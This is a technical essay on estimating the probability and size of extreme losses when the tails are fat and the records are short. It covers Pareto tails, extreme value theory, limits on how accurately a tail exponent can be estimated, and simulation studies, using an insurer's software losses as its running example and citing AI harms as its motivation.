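# Estimating the probability of extreme AI harms when losses are fat-tailed and data are few

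## Fat tails and the quantities an estimate needs

Estimates of extreme harm concern events larger than most, and often all, of those on record. Insurers and disaster agencies routinely make such estimates for earthquakes, floods and bank losses, and people now want them for failures and misuse of AI systems. How much we can trust an estimate depends largely on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. For some kinds of harm, this happens so quickly that nobody needs to plan for a loss many times larger than the biggest so far. For others, large losses become rare only slowly, so a few events make up most of the total, and the record may not yet include any of them.

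Suppose an insurer's analyst has records of forty losses from software failures over twenty years. Each exceeds $1 million, most are below $5 million, and the largest is about $12 million. Her manager asks for the chance of a loss above $1 billion. Because that is far larger than any recorded loss, she has to extrapolate, and her answer will depend on the shape she assumes for a part of the distribution she has never observed.

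### How fast the tail falls

That shape is easiest to see in the survival function, P(X > x), the probability that a loss X exceeds a level x. For the exponential distribution it equals e^(−λx), so every extra million dollars of loss multiplies the probability by the same factor. For the Pareto distribution, which starts at a threshold u, it equals (u/x)^α, so every doubling of the loss multiplies the probability by the same factor. QuantEcon's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, an online economics lecture, plots both on logarithmic axes, where the Pareto is a straight line and the exponential bends downward ever more steeply. The lognormal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve) also bends downward, but gently.

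The table below gives the three survival functions at multiples of the threshold. The Pareto has α = 1.5, so its mean is three times the threshold. The exponential has the same mean. The lognormal has the same mean and median as the Pareto, as in a QuantEcon exercise.

| Distribution | P(X > 10u) | P(X > 100u) | P(X > 1,000u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 28 | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 6 × 10^144 |
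| Lognormal | 1 in 19 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 180 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

At ten times the threshold, the probabilities under the three distributions agree to within a factor of two, and the Pareto gives the lowest. Under any of them, a file of forty losses would contain one or two that large. At a thousand times the threshold, which is the manager's billion, the lognormal and Pareto probabilities differ by a factor of more than 5,000, and the exponential probability is practically zero.

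A tail is fat when its survival function falls roughly as a power of x, so that P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α) for large x. The power α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The lognormal is not fat-tailed by this definition because its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. QuantEcon, like many textbooks, still calls it "heavy-tailed" because it falls more slowly than any exponential. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that a lognormal behaves like a thin tail when its variance is low and like a very thick one when its variance is high, so finding that losses are lognormal need not be reassuring. The stretched exponential, whose survival function is e^(−(x/c)^k) with k below 1, also falls faster than any power law but more slowly than any exponential.

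Taleb compares height and wealth to show why single events dominate under a fat tail. If two people's heights total 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people's wealth totals $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it and the other about a thousand dollars. The height example follows the normal distribution, where two independent deviations of three standard deviations (about 1.8 chances in a million) are far more likely than one of six (about one in a billion). Under a fat tail, the single large deviation is more likely. For the insurer, this means a ruinous year is much more likely to come from one enormous loss than from an unusually long run of moderate ones.

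### What the tail exponent decides

The exponent α also determines which averages are finite. The nth moment of a loss X is the expected value of X^n. The mean is the first moment, the variance requires the second, and the usual measures of skewness and of the weight of the extremes require the third and fourth. For the Pareto distribution, the nth moment is infinite exactly when α is n or less (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*).

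- At α = 0.8 even the mean is infinite.
- At α = 1.5 the mean is finite and the variance infinite.
- At α = 2.5 mean and variance are both finite, but the third moment is infinite.
- At α = 3.5 the first three moments are finite and the fourth is not.

The rule is easier to understand if one adds up the mean in tenfold bands of loss, from $1 million to $10 million, from $10 million to $100 million and so on. Each step up multiplies the size of the losses by 10 and their probability by 10^(−α), so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 10^(1−α). At α = 1.5 the factor is 0.32, so each band adds about a third as much as the one below it and the total converges to a finite value. At α = 0.8 the factor is 1.6, so each band adds more than the one below it and the total grows without limit. For the second moment, the factor is 10^(2−α), which is above 1 at α = 1.5, so the variance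 is infinite there even though the mean is finite.

Exponents for real losses cover much of this range. Chen and Wang collect published values of about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Returns on financial assets have thinner tails, typically with a finite mean and an infinite fourth or fifth moment, which puts them nearer to α = 3.5.

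### Four targets

"How big is the risk?" can mean at least four things, and forty losses bear on them very unequally.

One quantity an estimate needs is frequency, the number of events expected in a given time. The insurer's file records forty losses above $1 million in twenty years, so the frequency is two a year. This count doesn't show how far each loss exceeded $1 million.

The manager asked instead for the exceedance probability of a fixed level. PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013* (2013), a United Nations report, defines this as the likelihood that an event of at least a given magnitude occurs within a set period. It depends on both the frequency and the severity of losses. If α is 1.5, a single loss has a 1 in 32,000 chance of passing $1 billion, and with two losses a year the annual chance is about 1 in 16,000. Disaster agencies would call that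 a return period of 16,000 years. As PreventionWeb warns for its own 1-in-200-year example, a return period only restates the annual probability and does not predict when the event will occur. Halving the number of incidents would halve the annual chance, while raising α from 1.5 to 2 would cut it by a factor of about 32 even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

To find an extreme quantile, the analyst fixes a small probability and looks for the loss level that losses exceed with that probability. The UN disaster-risk office (UNDRR) calls this level the "probable maximum loss", and its *Methodology* gives the example of a 1-in-100-year loss, which losses have a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. The name is unfortunate because larger losses remain possible. With two losses a year, each loss has a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding the insurer's 1-in-100-year level, which is about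 $34 million at α = 1.5.

If the distribution were known, an exceedance probability would determine the corresponding quantile, and vice versa. When the distribution has to be estimated, a quantile estimate can be right on average but still be exceeded more or less often than intended. Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, works through the exponential case with 50 past observations. The standard estimate of the 99% quantile is right on average, but the next hundred observations will exceed it 1.22 times on average instead of once. This is because an underestimate adds more exceedances than an equally large overestimate removes.

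An estimate may also need the expected loss per year, which UNDRR calls the average annual loss and computes as the area under the loss exceedance curve, from frequent small events to rare catastrophic ones. At α = 1.5, the insurer has two losses a year with a mean of $3 million, so its expected annual loss is $6 million. At α = 0.8, the mean is infinite, and so is the expected annual loss.

A common shortcut for estimating expected harm multiplies the probability that losses exceed some level by the level itself. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) compares this product with the true expected loss from events above the level. Under thin tails the two converge as the level rises. Under a power law with α above 1, the product stays too small by a factor of α/(α − 1), which is 3 at α = 1.5 and nearly 8 at α = 1.15. When α is 1.5, losses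 above $1 billion average $3 billion, and those above $10 billion average $30 billion. Disasters therefore have no typical size, which is why Taleb objects to forecasts that treat "collapse" or "disaster" as a yes-or-no event. A forecast could get the probability of the event exactly right and still be far off on the expected harm.

### Extreme value theory

The insurer cannot predict its largest future loss from its largest loss so far, $12 million. If losses are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, then after forty of them the next has about a 1 in 40 chance of setting a record, whether the tail is thin or fat. The tail affects only how far a new record exceeds the old one. To extrapolate beyond the record, statisticians use extreme value theory, the study of maxima and of exceedances (observations above a high threshold).

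The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the first main result of extreme value theory, concerns the largest of n independent losses. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows to a limit that isn't a single point, that limit belongs to one of three families. Losses with power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family, while exponential, normal and lognormal losses lead to the Gumbel family. The Weibull family has a finite upper bound and arises only from losses that are also bounded above. The shape parameter ξ is positive for the Fréchet family, zero for the Gumbel and negative for the Weibull. For a power law, ξ = 1/α.

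Maxima waste most of a short record. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem makes use of every exceedance: for a high enough threshold u, the amount y by which a loss exceeds u follows approximately the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. If ξ is zero the formula turns into the exponential e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is negative the probability reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ. For a pure Pareto tail the approximation is exact. The chance of exceeding u + y, given that the loss exceeds u, is then (1 + y/u)^(−α), which is the same expression with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. The insurer's tail at α = 1.5 thus has ξ = 0.67 and σ = $0.67 million. Multiplying the formula by the probability that a loss exceeds u in the first place gives the exceedance probability of any higher level, a method that *Functional Peaks-over-threshold Analysis* (2020) describes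 as widely used for rare events.

The conditions for these theorems hold broadly, but not universally. A harder problem is that both theorems describe a limit. The approximation improves as the threshold rises, but fewer losses remain above it from which to estimate ξ. How much this harms the estimate needs separate treatment. Knowing the family is also not enough to determine the probability of an extreme loss. The exponential and the lognormal both belong to the Gumbel family, but in the table above they put the probability of the billion-dollar loss at 1 in 6 × 10^144 and 1 in 180 million, respectively.

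### Every real loss has a ceiling

No actual harm is infinite. A war or a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and a firm cannot lose more than it has. An infinite mean can therefore seem like a reason to reject the whole approach. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, acknowledge that a loss with an upper limit H has finite moments of every order and, strictly speaking, cannot belong to the Fréchet family. Such a loss is even light-tailed by QuantEcon's formal definition.

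A power law remains usable because H, the upper bound on losses, usually lies far beyond the data. Taleb and Cirillo show that the true, bounded tail and the apparent, unbounded one are almost indistinguishable until losses come close to H, which observed losses seldom do. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the point to pandemic deaths, whose mean is only "apparently" infinite. A power law for real harm therefore describes only losses between some threshold and a point below H. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, and they caution that truncating the tail by hand can give varying or misleading results.

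Suppose events that kill at least 1,000 people follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, and any event that would exceed a world population of 8 billion is counted as 8 billion deaths. This ceiling makes the mean finite, at about 116,000 deaths per event. But a fifth of the mean comes from events that reach the ceiling, and each event has only about a 1 in 330,000 chance of doing so. Lowering the ceiling to 800 million would reduce the mean to about 72,000. The mean therefore depends heavily on events that no record contains, and methods for correcting a fitted power law for its ceiling cannot remove that dependence.

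To apply this arithmetic to AI, we need to know how much we can learn about a fat tail from a few dozen losses, and whether the harms from AI failures and misuse have such a tail over a range wide enough to matter.

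## What theorems say about estimating a tail

An analyst's task is easiest when losses above a known threshold u follow the Pareto formula exactly, because then only the exponent α is unknown. The standard way to estimate it, which the statistician Bruce Hill published in 1975, takes the k losses above u, divides each by u, averages the natural logarithms and inverts the average:

α̂ = 1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(Xᵢ/u)].

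The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* derive this formula by maximum likelihood, which means finding the α that makes the recorded losses most probable. The logarithm ln(X/u) exceeds t exactly when X exceeds u·e^t, which for a Pareto loss has probability e^(−αt). So ln(X/u) is exponential with mean 1/α, and the average of k such logarithms estimates 1/α. An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the relative error of the average is 1/√k, and the standard error of α̂ is about α/√k.

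Replacing Hill's estimator with a more sophisticated one would not help much. Beirlant, Bouquiaux and Werker showed in *Semiparametric lower bounds for tail-index estimation* (2006) that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator that converges as fast as Hill's has a smaller variance.

### Thirty exceedances

Suppose a record contains 30 exceedances and the estimate is 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√30, or about 0.27, and the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 0.96 to 2.04. The table gives the chance that a loss above u also exceeds some higher level, for the estimate and for each end of the interval.

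| Level | α = 0.963 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10u | 1 in 9 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 109 |
| 100u | 1 in 84 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1,000u | 1 in 775 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The logarithm of the probability is −α·ln(x/u), so an error in α matters more the further one extrapolates beyond the threshold. At ten times the threshold, the upper end of the interval for the probability is 12 times the lower end, and each further tenfold step multiplies that ratio by 12. At a thousand times the threshold, the interval runs from 8 in 10 million to 1.3 in 1,000.

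The interval also reaches below 1, where the mean is infinite, but only because it uses a normal approximation that is slightly off at k = 30. The exact 95% interval for a Pareto tail runs from 1.01 to 2.08, so the mean is finite throughout, though at the lower end it is more than 80 times the threshold. The exact 99% interval starts at 0.89, which again allows an infinite mean. Thus 30 losses are too few to tell whether the average loss is twice the threshold or infinite.

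The insurer in the previous section has forty losses, which narrow the 95% interval for α only to 1.04–1.96. Over that interval, the chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds $1 billion ranges from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 780,000. Estimating that chance to within a factor of two either way would take about 860 exceedances. At two losses a year, she would need 430 years of records, and would have to assume that software and its users did not change in that time.

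### Where the fat tail does its damage

The fat tail is only partly responsible for this. Suppose the amounts by which losses exceed $1 million are exponential with a mean of $2 million, which gives the same average loss as the Pareto with α = 1.5. The analyst estimates the decay rate as one divided by the average excess. This is Hill's calculation without the logarithms, and its relative error is again 1/√k.

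For equally rare events, the estimated probability is as uncertain under a thin tail as under a fat one. With 30 exceedances, she estimates that a loss has a 1 in 32,000 chance of exceeding about $22 million under the exponential tail, or $1 billion under the Pareto tail. In both cases, the 95% interval for that probability runs from 1.3 in 1,000 to 8 in 10 million.

The difference appears when she fixes the probability and estimates the loss. Under the exponential tail, the loss exceeded with probability 1 in 32,000 lies between $16 million and $33 million, a factor of about 2. Under the Pareto tail, it lies between $160 million and $47 billion, a factor of about 290. The average loss also has a much wider range under the Pareto tail, from $2 million to infinity, compared with $2.5 million to $4.1 million under the exponential tail.

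So a short record leaves the probabilities of rare events uncertain under any tail, and a fat tail also makes it very uncertain how much money or how many lives are at stake. To cover the whole interval, a planner would have to prepare for a loss 1.5 times the best estimate with the exponential tail, and 47 times the best estimate with the Pareto tail. At a fixed level of $1 billion, the exponential probability is far more uncertain in relative terms than the Pareto one, but this has no practical importance because every rate of decay in the interval puts the exponential probability below 1 in 10^139.

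### Two tails that nobody can tell apart

All these figures assume that the Pareto formula holds exactly from u upwards. An analyst who isn't willing to assume this can fit the generalized Pareto distribution, which leaves the scale σ free as well as the shape ξ. This gives less bias for some tails that only approach the Pareto shape, but according to *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, it multiplies the variance of the estimated shape by (α + 1)², or 6.25 at α = 1.5. With 30 exceedances, the 95% interval for ξ then runs from 0.07 to 1.26, which corresponds to α between 0.8 and 14. The analyst would need nearly 190 exceedances to match the precision that Hill's estimator had with 30.

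Even the generalized Pareto is only a formula, and a sample does little to constrain the tail beyond its largest losses. *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (Novak, 2014) shows this most clearly, with a construction used to prove limits on how accurate any estimator can be.

He considers two distributions. The first is an exact Pareto, which I'll call the straight tail because it plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The second, which I'll call the bent tail, is identical up to some high level L but has a larger exponent beyond L, so it is thinner there.

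With the insurer's numbers, both tails start at $1 million with α = 1.5, and the bent tail switches to an exponent of 2.5 at $100 million. Under either distribution, a loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding $100 million, so a file of forty losses has a 96% chance of containing none that large. Any such file is equally probable under both tails, so it provides no evidence for one over the other. Yet the probability that a loss exceeds $1 billion is 1 in 32,000 under the straight tail and 1 in 320,000 under the bent tail, and at $10 billion the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

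Novak turns this into a bound with the Hellinger distance d, a measure of how little two distributions overlap (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never produce the same outcome). An estimate cannot lie within half the gap between the two exponents of both of them at once. It follows, after some algebra, that under at least one of the two distributions any estimator misses the true exponent by half the gap or more with probability at least

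(1 − d²)^(2n) / 4,

where n is the number of losses. For the straight and bent tails above, d² is about 0.00003. With forty losses, any estimator whatever therefore has nearly a 25% chance, under one tail or the other, of being wrong by 0.5 or more. The bound does not fall below 5% until the file holds about 25,000 losses, of which some 25 would exceed $100 million.

The tail can also become heavier beyond a high level. Beirlant and colleagues build their own pairs of distributions, which again agree up to a high level, but the exponent can rise or fall above it. If the exponent of the insurer's tail dropped to 0.5 above $100 million, the chance of a billion-dollar loss would be 1 in 3,200, and her file would most likely look the same.

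### How fast the error can shrink

Beirlant and colleagues prove that no estimator of the tail exponent is uniformly consistent over the class of all distributions with power-law tails. This means that no sample size, however large, guarantees a small error for every distribution in the class. A guarantee requires a limit on how far the tail may depart from an exact power law.

The usual limit has the form

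P(X > x) = C·x^(−α)·(1 + ε(x)), where |ε(x)| is at most a constant times x^(−αb).

The number b measures how quickly the tail approaches a power law as losses grow. The permitted departure from a power law shrinks in proportion to x^(−αb), and so to the b-th power of the exceedance probability. Moving from a level exceeded by 1 in 10 losses to one exceeded by 1 in 1,000 therefore cuts the permitted departure by a factor of 100 if b = 1, but only by a factor of 10 if b = 0.5. For an exact Pareto, b is infinite. *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient* (Carpentier and Kim, 2013) notes that a tail with a small b is close to a power law only at very high levels.

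Under this condition Hall and Welsh (1984), in *Best Attainable Rates of Convergence for Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, found the best possible speed of learning. With n losses, the error in α cannot shrink uniformly faster than

n^(−b/(2b+1)),

and they exhibited simple estimators that reach this rate. Here n counts every loss in the file, including those below whatever threshold the analyst ends up using.

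Novak's two tails show where the exponent b/(2b+1) comes from. Let p be the probability that a loss exceeds the level where the two tails start to differ. Of n losses, about np lie beyond that level, and only those help to tell the tails apart. By Hill's formula, they determine the tail exponent α to within roughly α/√(np), so a smaller bend in the tail can't be detected. The condition on ε(x) allows a bend of size about p^b at that level. The worst case is the level where the largest allowed bend is just too small to detect. Setting p^b equal to 1/√(np), ignoring constants, gives p = n^(−1/(2b+1)), so the undetected bend has size p^b = n^(−b/(2b+1)).

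The same trade-off appears in practice as the choice of a threshold. For Hill's estimator of 1/α, *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* gives the mean squared error as approximately

A·u^α/n + B²·u^(−2αb),

where A and B depend on the distribution. The first term, variance, grows with the threshold u, and the second, squared bias, falls. Every estimator of the exponent faces this dilemma, as Boucheron and Thomas note in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (2015). The u that minimizes the sum gives exactly the Hall–Welsh rate, and the number of losses above it grows only as n^(2b/(2b+1)). Constants aside, a file of 1,000 losses thus supplies about 100 usable exceedances at b = 1 and about 30 at b = 0.5, which brings the analyst back to the example she started with.

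The next table shows how much more data it takes to improve an estimate, using Student's t distributions as examples. These look like the normal curve but have power-law tails. For ν degrees of freedom, Boucheron and Thomas give the tail exponent as ν and b as 2/ν.

| b | Example | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | exact Pareto | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
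| 2 | Student's t, ν = 1 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 320 times |
| 1 | Student's t, ν = 2 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | Student's t, ν = 4 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.2 | Student's t, ν = 10 | n^(−1/7) | 128 times | 10 million times |

To halve the error in the exponent, an insurer with forty losses would need 320 in all at b = 1 and 640 at b = 0.5. These figures are based only on rates, so the constants could make them somewhat lower or higher. Novak proves a bound with the same power of n for quantiles, but only for moderately extreme ones. At b = 1 with 1,000 losses, these quantiles are levels that something like 1 in 10 losses exceeds. An analyst who wants the 1-in-32,000 level has to extrapolate much further, and the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the distance.

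### When b is unknown as well

The analyst needs b to choose the best threshold, but she hardly ever knows it. Carpentier and Kim worked out how much accuracy she loses as a result. Their estimator uses the thresholds e, e², e³ and so on. At each one, it compares the fraction of losses above that threshold with the fraction above the next, because for an exact Pareto the logarithm of the ratio is α. It then picks the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees, to within sampling error, with the estimates from all the higher thresholds that still have enough losses above them.

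This procedure achieves an error of order (n/log log n)^(−b/(2b+1)) without using b. Carpentier and Kim also prove that, for any estimator, there is some distribution in the class on which the error reaches that order with probability at least a quarter, so the extra factor of (log log n)^(b/(2b+1)) is unavoidable. The factor is small. At b = 1 it is about 1.25 for a thousand losses and 1.4 for a million.

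I think the more troublesome result in their paper is that b itself cannot be estimated consistently across this class of distributions. An analyst can use a method that adapts to the unknown b, but she generally can't tell from the data which row of the table above applies, or how close her estimate is likely to be. The difficulty goes away under a stricter condition, where the departure from the power law must shrink like x^(−αb), not faster. Hall and Welsh's *Adaptive Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, published a year after their first paper, shows how to adapt to the unknown features of such a distribution, and in that setting b can be estimated too. But the stricter condition excludes some tails with change points, which are the kind a worried analyst has in mind.

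### The mean has no confidence interval

Some decisions depend on the average loss rather than the tail exponent. For these, an older theorem by Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage (1956) sets a stricter limit. Suppose we assume only that the mean is finite, that it could be any number, and that a mixture of any two distributions we allow is also allowed. Then no method that always returns a bounded confidence interval for the mean can guarantee any coverage. Whatever the sample size, some allowed distribution makes the interval miss the true mean almost every time. This holds even if we also assume that all the higher moments are finite.

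Because losses cannot be negative, the difficulty is in bounding their mean from above. Chen (2023) states in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that, without further restrictions, no finite sample yields a nontrivial upper confidence bound for the mean.

The proof contaminates the insurer's distribution, which has a mean of $3 million, by replacing on average 1 loss in 100,000 with a loss of $1 trillion. This raises the true mean to $13 million, but a file of forty losses has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing a trillion-dollar loss, so it almost always looks the same as before. Larger and rarer losses can raise the mean by any amount while making the change even harder to notice. An upper bound that holds under all such changes must therefore be infinite.

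A known ceiling on losses makes a finite upper bound on the expected loss possible again, but that bound may not be useful. Suppose the analyst assumes only that no loss can exceed $1 trillion. If each loss had a 5% chance of being that large, the expected loss would be at least $50 billion, yet 13% of files of forty losses would contain no loss of that size. A method that may fail for only 5% of files must therefore return an upper bound of at least $50 billion for most of the files without such a loss. The insurer's file is one of these, and its average loss is a few million dollars.

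The theorem is so strong because it places no restriction on the tail. If the analyst assumes an exact Pareto tail, she can compute an interval for the mean whenever the interval for α stays above 1, as the thirty-loss example showed. The interval for the mean then depends on an assumption about losses she has never seen.

### Does the reasoning go round in a circle?

Some conclude from results like these that nobody can estimate such risks at all. Taleb and Pilpel (2004) make the most direct version of this argument in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*. They argue that we need to know the distribution to tell whether a sample is large enough, because forty observations are plenty for some distributions and far too few for others. But we can't observe a distribution directly, so we have to infer it from the sample, which requires already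 knowing that the sample is large enough. They call this a regress and compare it to the paradox of the Cretan who says that Cretans are liars.

Taleb and Pilpel illustrate their argument with four hidden generators of numbers. The first is a die and the second follows the normal distribution, and an observer can learn the average of either quickly. The third nearly always draws from a normal distribution but occasionally, say once in 1,000 draws, switches to a component with far larger values. Until it switches, its output can't be distinguished from the second generator's. The fourth has a tail so fat that it has no mean, and they treat a generator that keeps changing unpredictably as equivalent to it. They argue that an observer who can't rule out the last two kinds isn't justified in putting any probability on future extremes, however much data he has.

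The argument is right that data alone are never enough, and Novak's tails and Bahadur and Savage's theorem show much the same thing more precisely. But I don't think the conclusion follows, for three reasons.

An analyst can estimate a tail without first choosing a distribution. Hill's estimator converges to the true value for every tail that behaves like a power law at high levels, provided that the number of exceedances grows while their share of the sample shrinks. Boucheron and Thomas point out that it converges only for such tails. Carpentier and Kim prove a similar result for an estimator that has a threshold fixed in advance and needs no knowledge of α or b. No rate of convergence holds for all these distributions without a further assumption. If the analyst sets a lower limit on b and some limits on α and the constants, she gets such a rate and can work out from the limits how large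 a sample is enough. This is an assumption about smoothness, and it is much weaker than choosing a distribution.

An infinite mean does not prevent learning either. Taleb and Pilpel's claim that their fourth generator never converges is about its moments. For a fixed generator with α = 0.8, thirty exceedances give an estimate of α with a standard error of 0.15, the same relative precision as for a thin tail. The analyst can estimate how often losses will exceed $100 million even though the losses have no finite mean.

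The generator's rare component can be detected, but it may take many draws. A component that appears on average once in 1,000 draws has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000. Simulation is needed to estimate how long a sample average then takes to settle.

This reply has limits, which are severe with only forty losses. Consistency describes how an estimator behaves as the sample grows indefinitely. Carpentier and Kim's error bound for their adaptive estimator requires a minimum sample size, which by their formula is about 15 billion losses when α = 1.5, b = 1 and the constants equal 1. Such conditions are there to make a proof work and are usually far too cautious, so smaller samples may still be useful, but the insurer can't cite the theorem to support her estimate. All the positive results also assume independent losses from a fixed distribution, so they don't cover a generator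 that keeps changing.

An analyst still has to justify the smoothness assumption. Taleb and Pilpel remark that a million tosses of a coin do not rule out that it will explode like a nuclear bomb on the next one. We rule that out because we know some physics. To rule out a bend in the tail at $100 million, the analyst needs the same kind of knowledge about what causes the losses and what could make one ten times larger than any so far.

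## What simulated samples show at realistic sizes

The convergence rates in the previous section leave out constants, so an analyst can't use them to determine whether forty losses, or a thousand, are enough. To find out by simulation, a researcher chooses a distribution with a known exponent and mean, draws thousands of samples of a realistic size from it, and applies the same estimator to each. The spread of the estimates around the true value measures the error that an analyst with one such sample should expect.

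### How slowly an average settles

The average of a file of losses should approach the true mean as the file grows. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of how quickly this happens. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of the sum of n losses, which is the average distance between that sum and its expected value. Under a normal distribution M(n) grows as √n, so the error of the average, M(n)/n, shrinks as 1/√n. When the largest loss dominates the sum, M(n) grows almost in proportion to n, and adding losses hardly improves the average. Taleb's κ (kappa) places a distribution between these extremes:

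M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

κ is 0 for the normal distribution and approaches 1 as averaging stops reducing the error. Its value depends on n, the number of draws. For a sum of two draws, Taleb gives 0.29 for a Student's t with α = 3, 0.465 for a Pareto with α = 3 and 0.724 for a Pareto with α = 1.5. The first two distributions have the same exponent and finite variance, but the Pareto's average settles more slowly because the t has a bell-shaped centre that dampens the fluctuations of its average.

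Taleb then estimates how many observations an average needs to be as accurate as the average of 30 normal observations, with all distributions scaled to the same M(1). His approximation, 30^(1/(1 − κ)), gives 120 for the Student's t and 543 for the Pareto with α = 3. For α ≈ 1.14, the exponent he matches to the "80/20" rule, he reports more than a billion. For the insurer's α = 1.5, the formula gives 30^3.62, or roughly 220,000.

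These figures are too high, because the approximation doesn't follow from the definition of κ. By that definition, the error of the average is M(1)·n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)). Setting it equal to the normal error, M(1)/√30, gives

n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ))),

which is smaller than Taleb's figure whenever κ lies between 0 and 1. The κ in this formula should also be the one for a sum of n draws. Taleb uses the larger value for two draws, although his own table shows κ falling as the sum gets longer.

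| Distribution | Taleb's approximation | From the definition of κ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 30 |
| Student's t, α = 3 | 120 | 44 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 543 | about 60 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 220,000 | about 450 |
| Pareto, α = 1.14 | over a billion | one to two million |

The 44 comes from an exact formula for M(n) in the paper's appendix. At α = 1.5, Taleb's slides, *The Law of Large Numbers in the Real World*, also give a figure in the hundreds, between 567 and 737 observations. The slides use a related family with the same exponent and match the scales differently.

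Even by the smaller figures, the insurer's forty losses estimate the mean only about as precisely as seven normal observations would. If the true mean is $3 million, the mean of forty such losses is off by about $0.9 million on average.

### The share that comes from the largest events

People often describe a fat tail by the share of total harm that the worst events cause. For a Pareto distribution, the most harmful fraction q of events causes q^((α−1)/α) of the total harm, so at α = 1.1 the top 1% of events cause 66% of it. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) simulated samples from this distribution and measured the share directly in each one.

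| Sample size | Average share of the top 1% | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 54% | 52% |
| 100 million | 61% | 59% |
| True value | 66% | 66% |

It took a hundredfold increase in the sample to halve the bias the first time, and a thousandfold increase to halve it again.

The bias arises because most samples contain none of the very largest events. When one appears, it adds to both the top group's losses and the total, so the top share can approach 100% but never exceed it. The few samples with such an event therefore can't make up for the many without one. Taleb and Douady prove that the expected share in a sample is below the true share at every sample size and rises as the sample grows. Harm recorded in an incident database will therefore tend to look more concentrated as entries accumulate, even if the events themselves haven't changed.

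An exponent of 1.1 is a severe case, and the bias becomes weak near α = 2. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating α first and then calculating the share from the formula. The result then depends much less on whether the sample includes a giant event, but it is still sensitive to α. The top 1% of losses account for 22% of the total at α = 1.5 and 46% at α = 1.2, and both exponents lie well inside the insurer's 95% interval.

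### When the losses really are Pareto

The same two-step method works for the mean. Taleb argues for it in his slides, where he writes, "We cannot use the mean to estimate the mean." An analyst instead estimates α with Hill's formula and substitutes the estimate into α/(α − 1), which is the mean of a Pareto distribution in multiples of its threshold.

In *How to not get fooled by the "Empirical Distribution"*, Salazar (2020) tested the advice on simulated samples of two sizes, with 100,000 samples of each size. He drew them from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 and a threshold of 1, which has a true mean of 6.

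| Sample size | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sample mean | 3.34 | 3.99 | 5.12 |
| 100 | Plug-in mean | 4.47 | 5.93 | 8.95 |
| 1,000 | Sample mean | 4.16 | 4.64 | 5.42 |
| 1,000 | Plug-in mean | 5.42 | 6.00 | 6.71 |

More than three quarters of the sample means are too low at both sample sizes. The plug-in estimates centre on the true value, and with 1,000 observations half of them fall within about 12% of it.

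An artefact of Salazar's code explains most of the sample mean's apparent advantage in samples of 100, where the plug-in estimate averages 67 and the sample mean averages 5.74. The code replaces any estimate of α below 1 with 1.0005, which gives those samples a mean of 2,001. About 3% of samples of 100 produce such an estimate, and they contribute about 56 of the 67. The plug-in method actually implies an infinite mean for these samples, so an analyst with one of them would learn only that the mean could be very large. With 1,000 observations, estimates of α below 1 practically never occur, and the largest plug-in estimate in the whole simulation is 48, compared with almost 190,000 for the largest sample mean.

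The plug-in method's advantage over the sample mean grows with sample size. In Taleb's simulations, the average error of the sample mean is twice that of the plug-in mean at 1,000 observations and 4.7 times at 100,000. The plug-in error shrinks roughly as 1/√n because it depends only on the error in α, while the sample mean's error shrinks more slowly, as n^(−(1−1/α)), when α is between 1 and 2.

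For the insurer, with forty losses and a true α of 1.5, the plug-in mean would fall between $2.5 million and $3.8 million half the time, and between $1.9 million and $9 million 95% of the time. That is precise enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether a premium of $20 million per loss is far too high.

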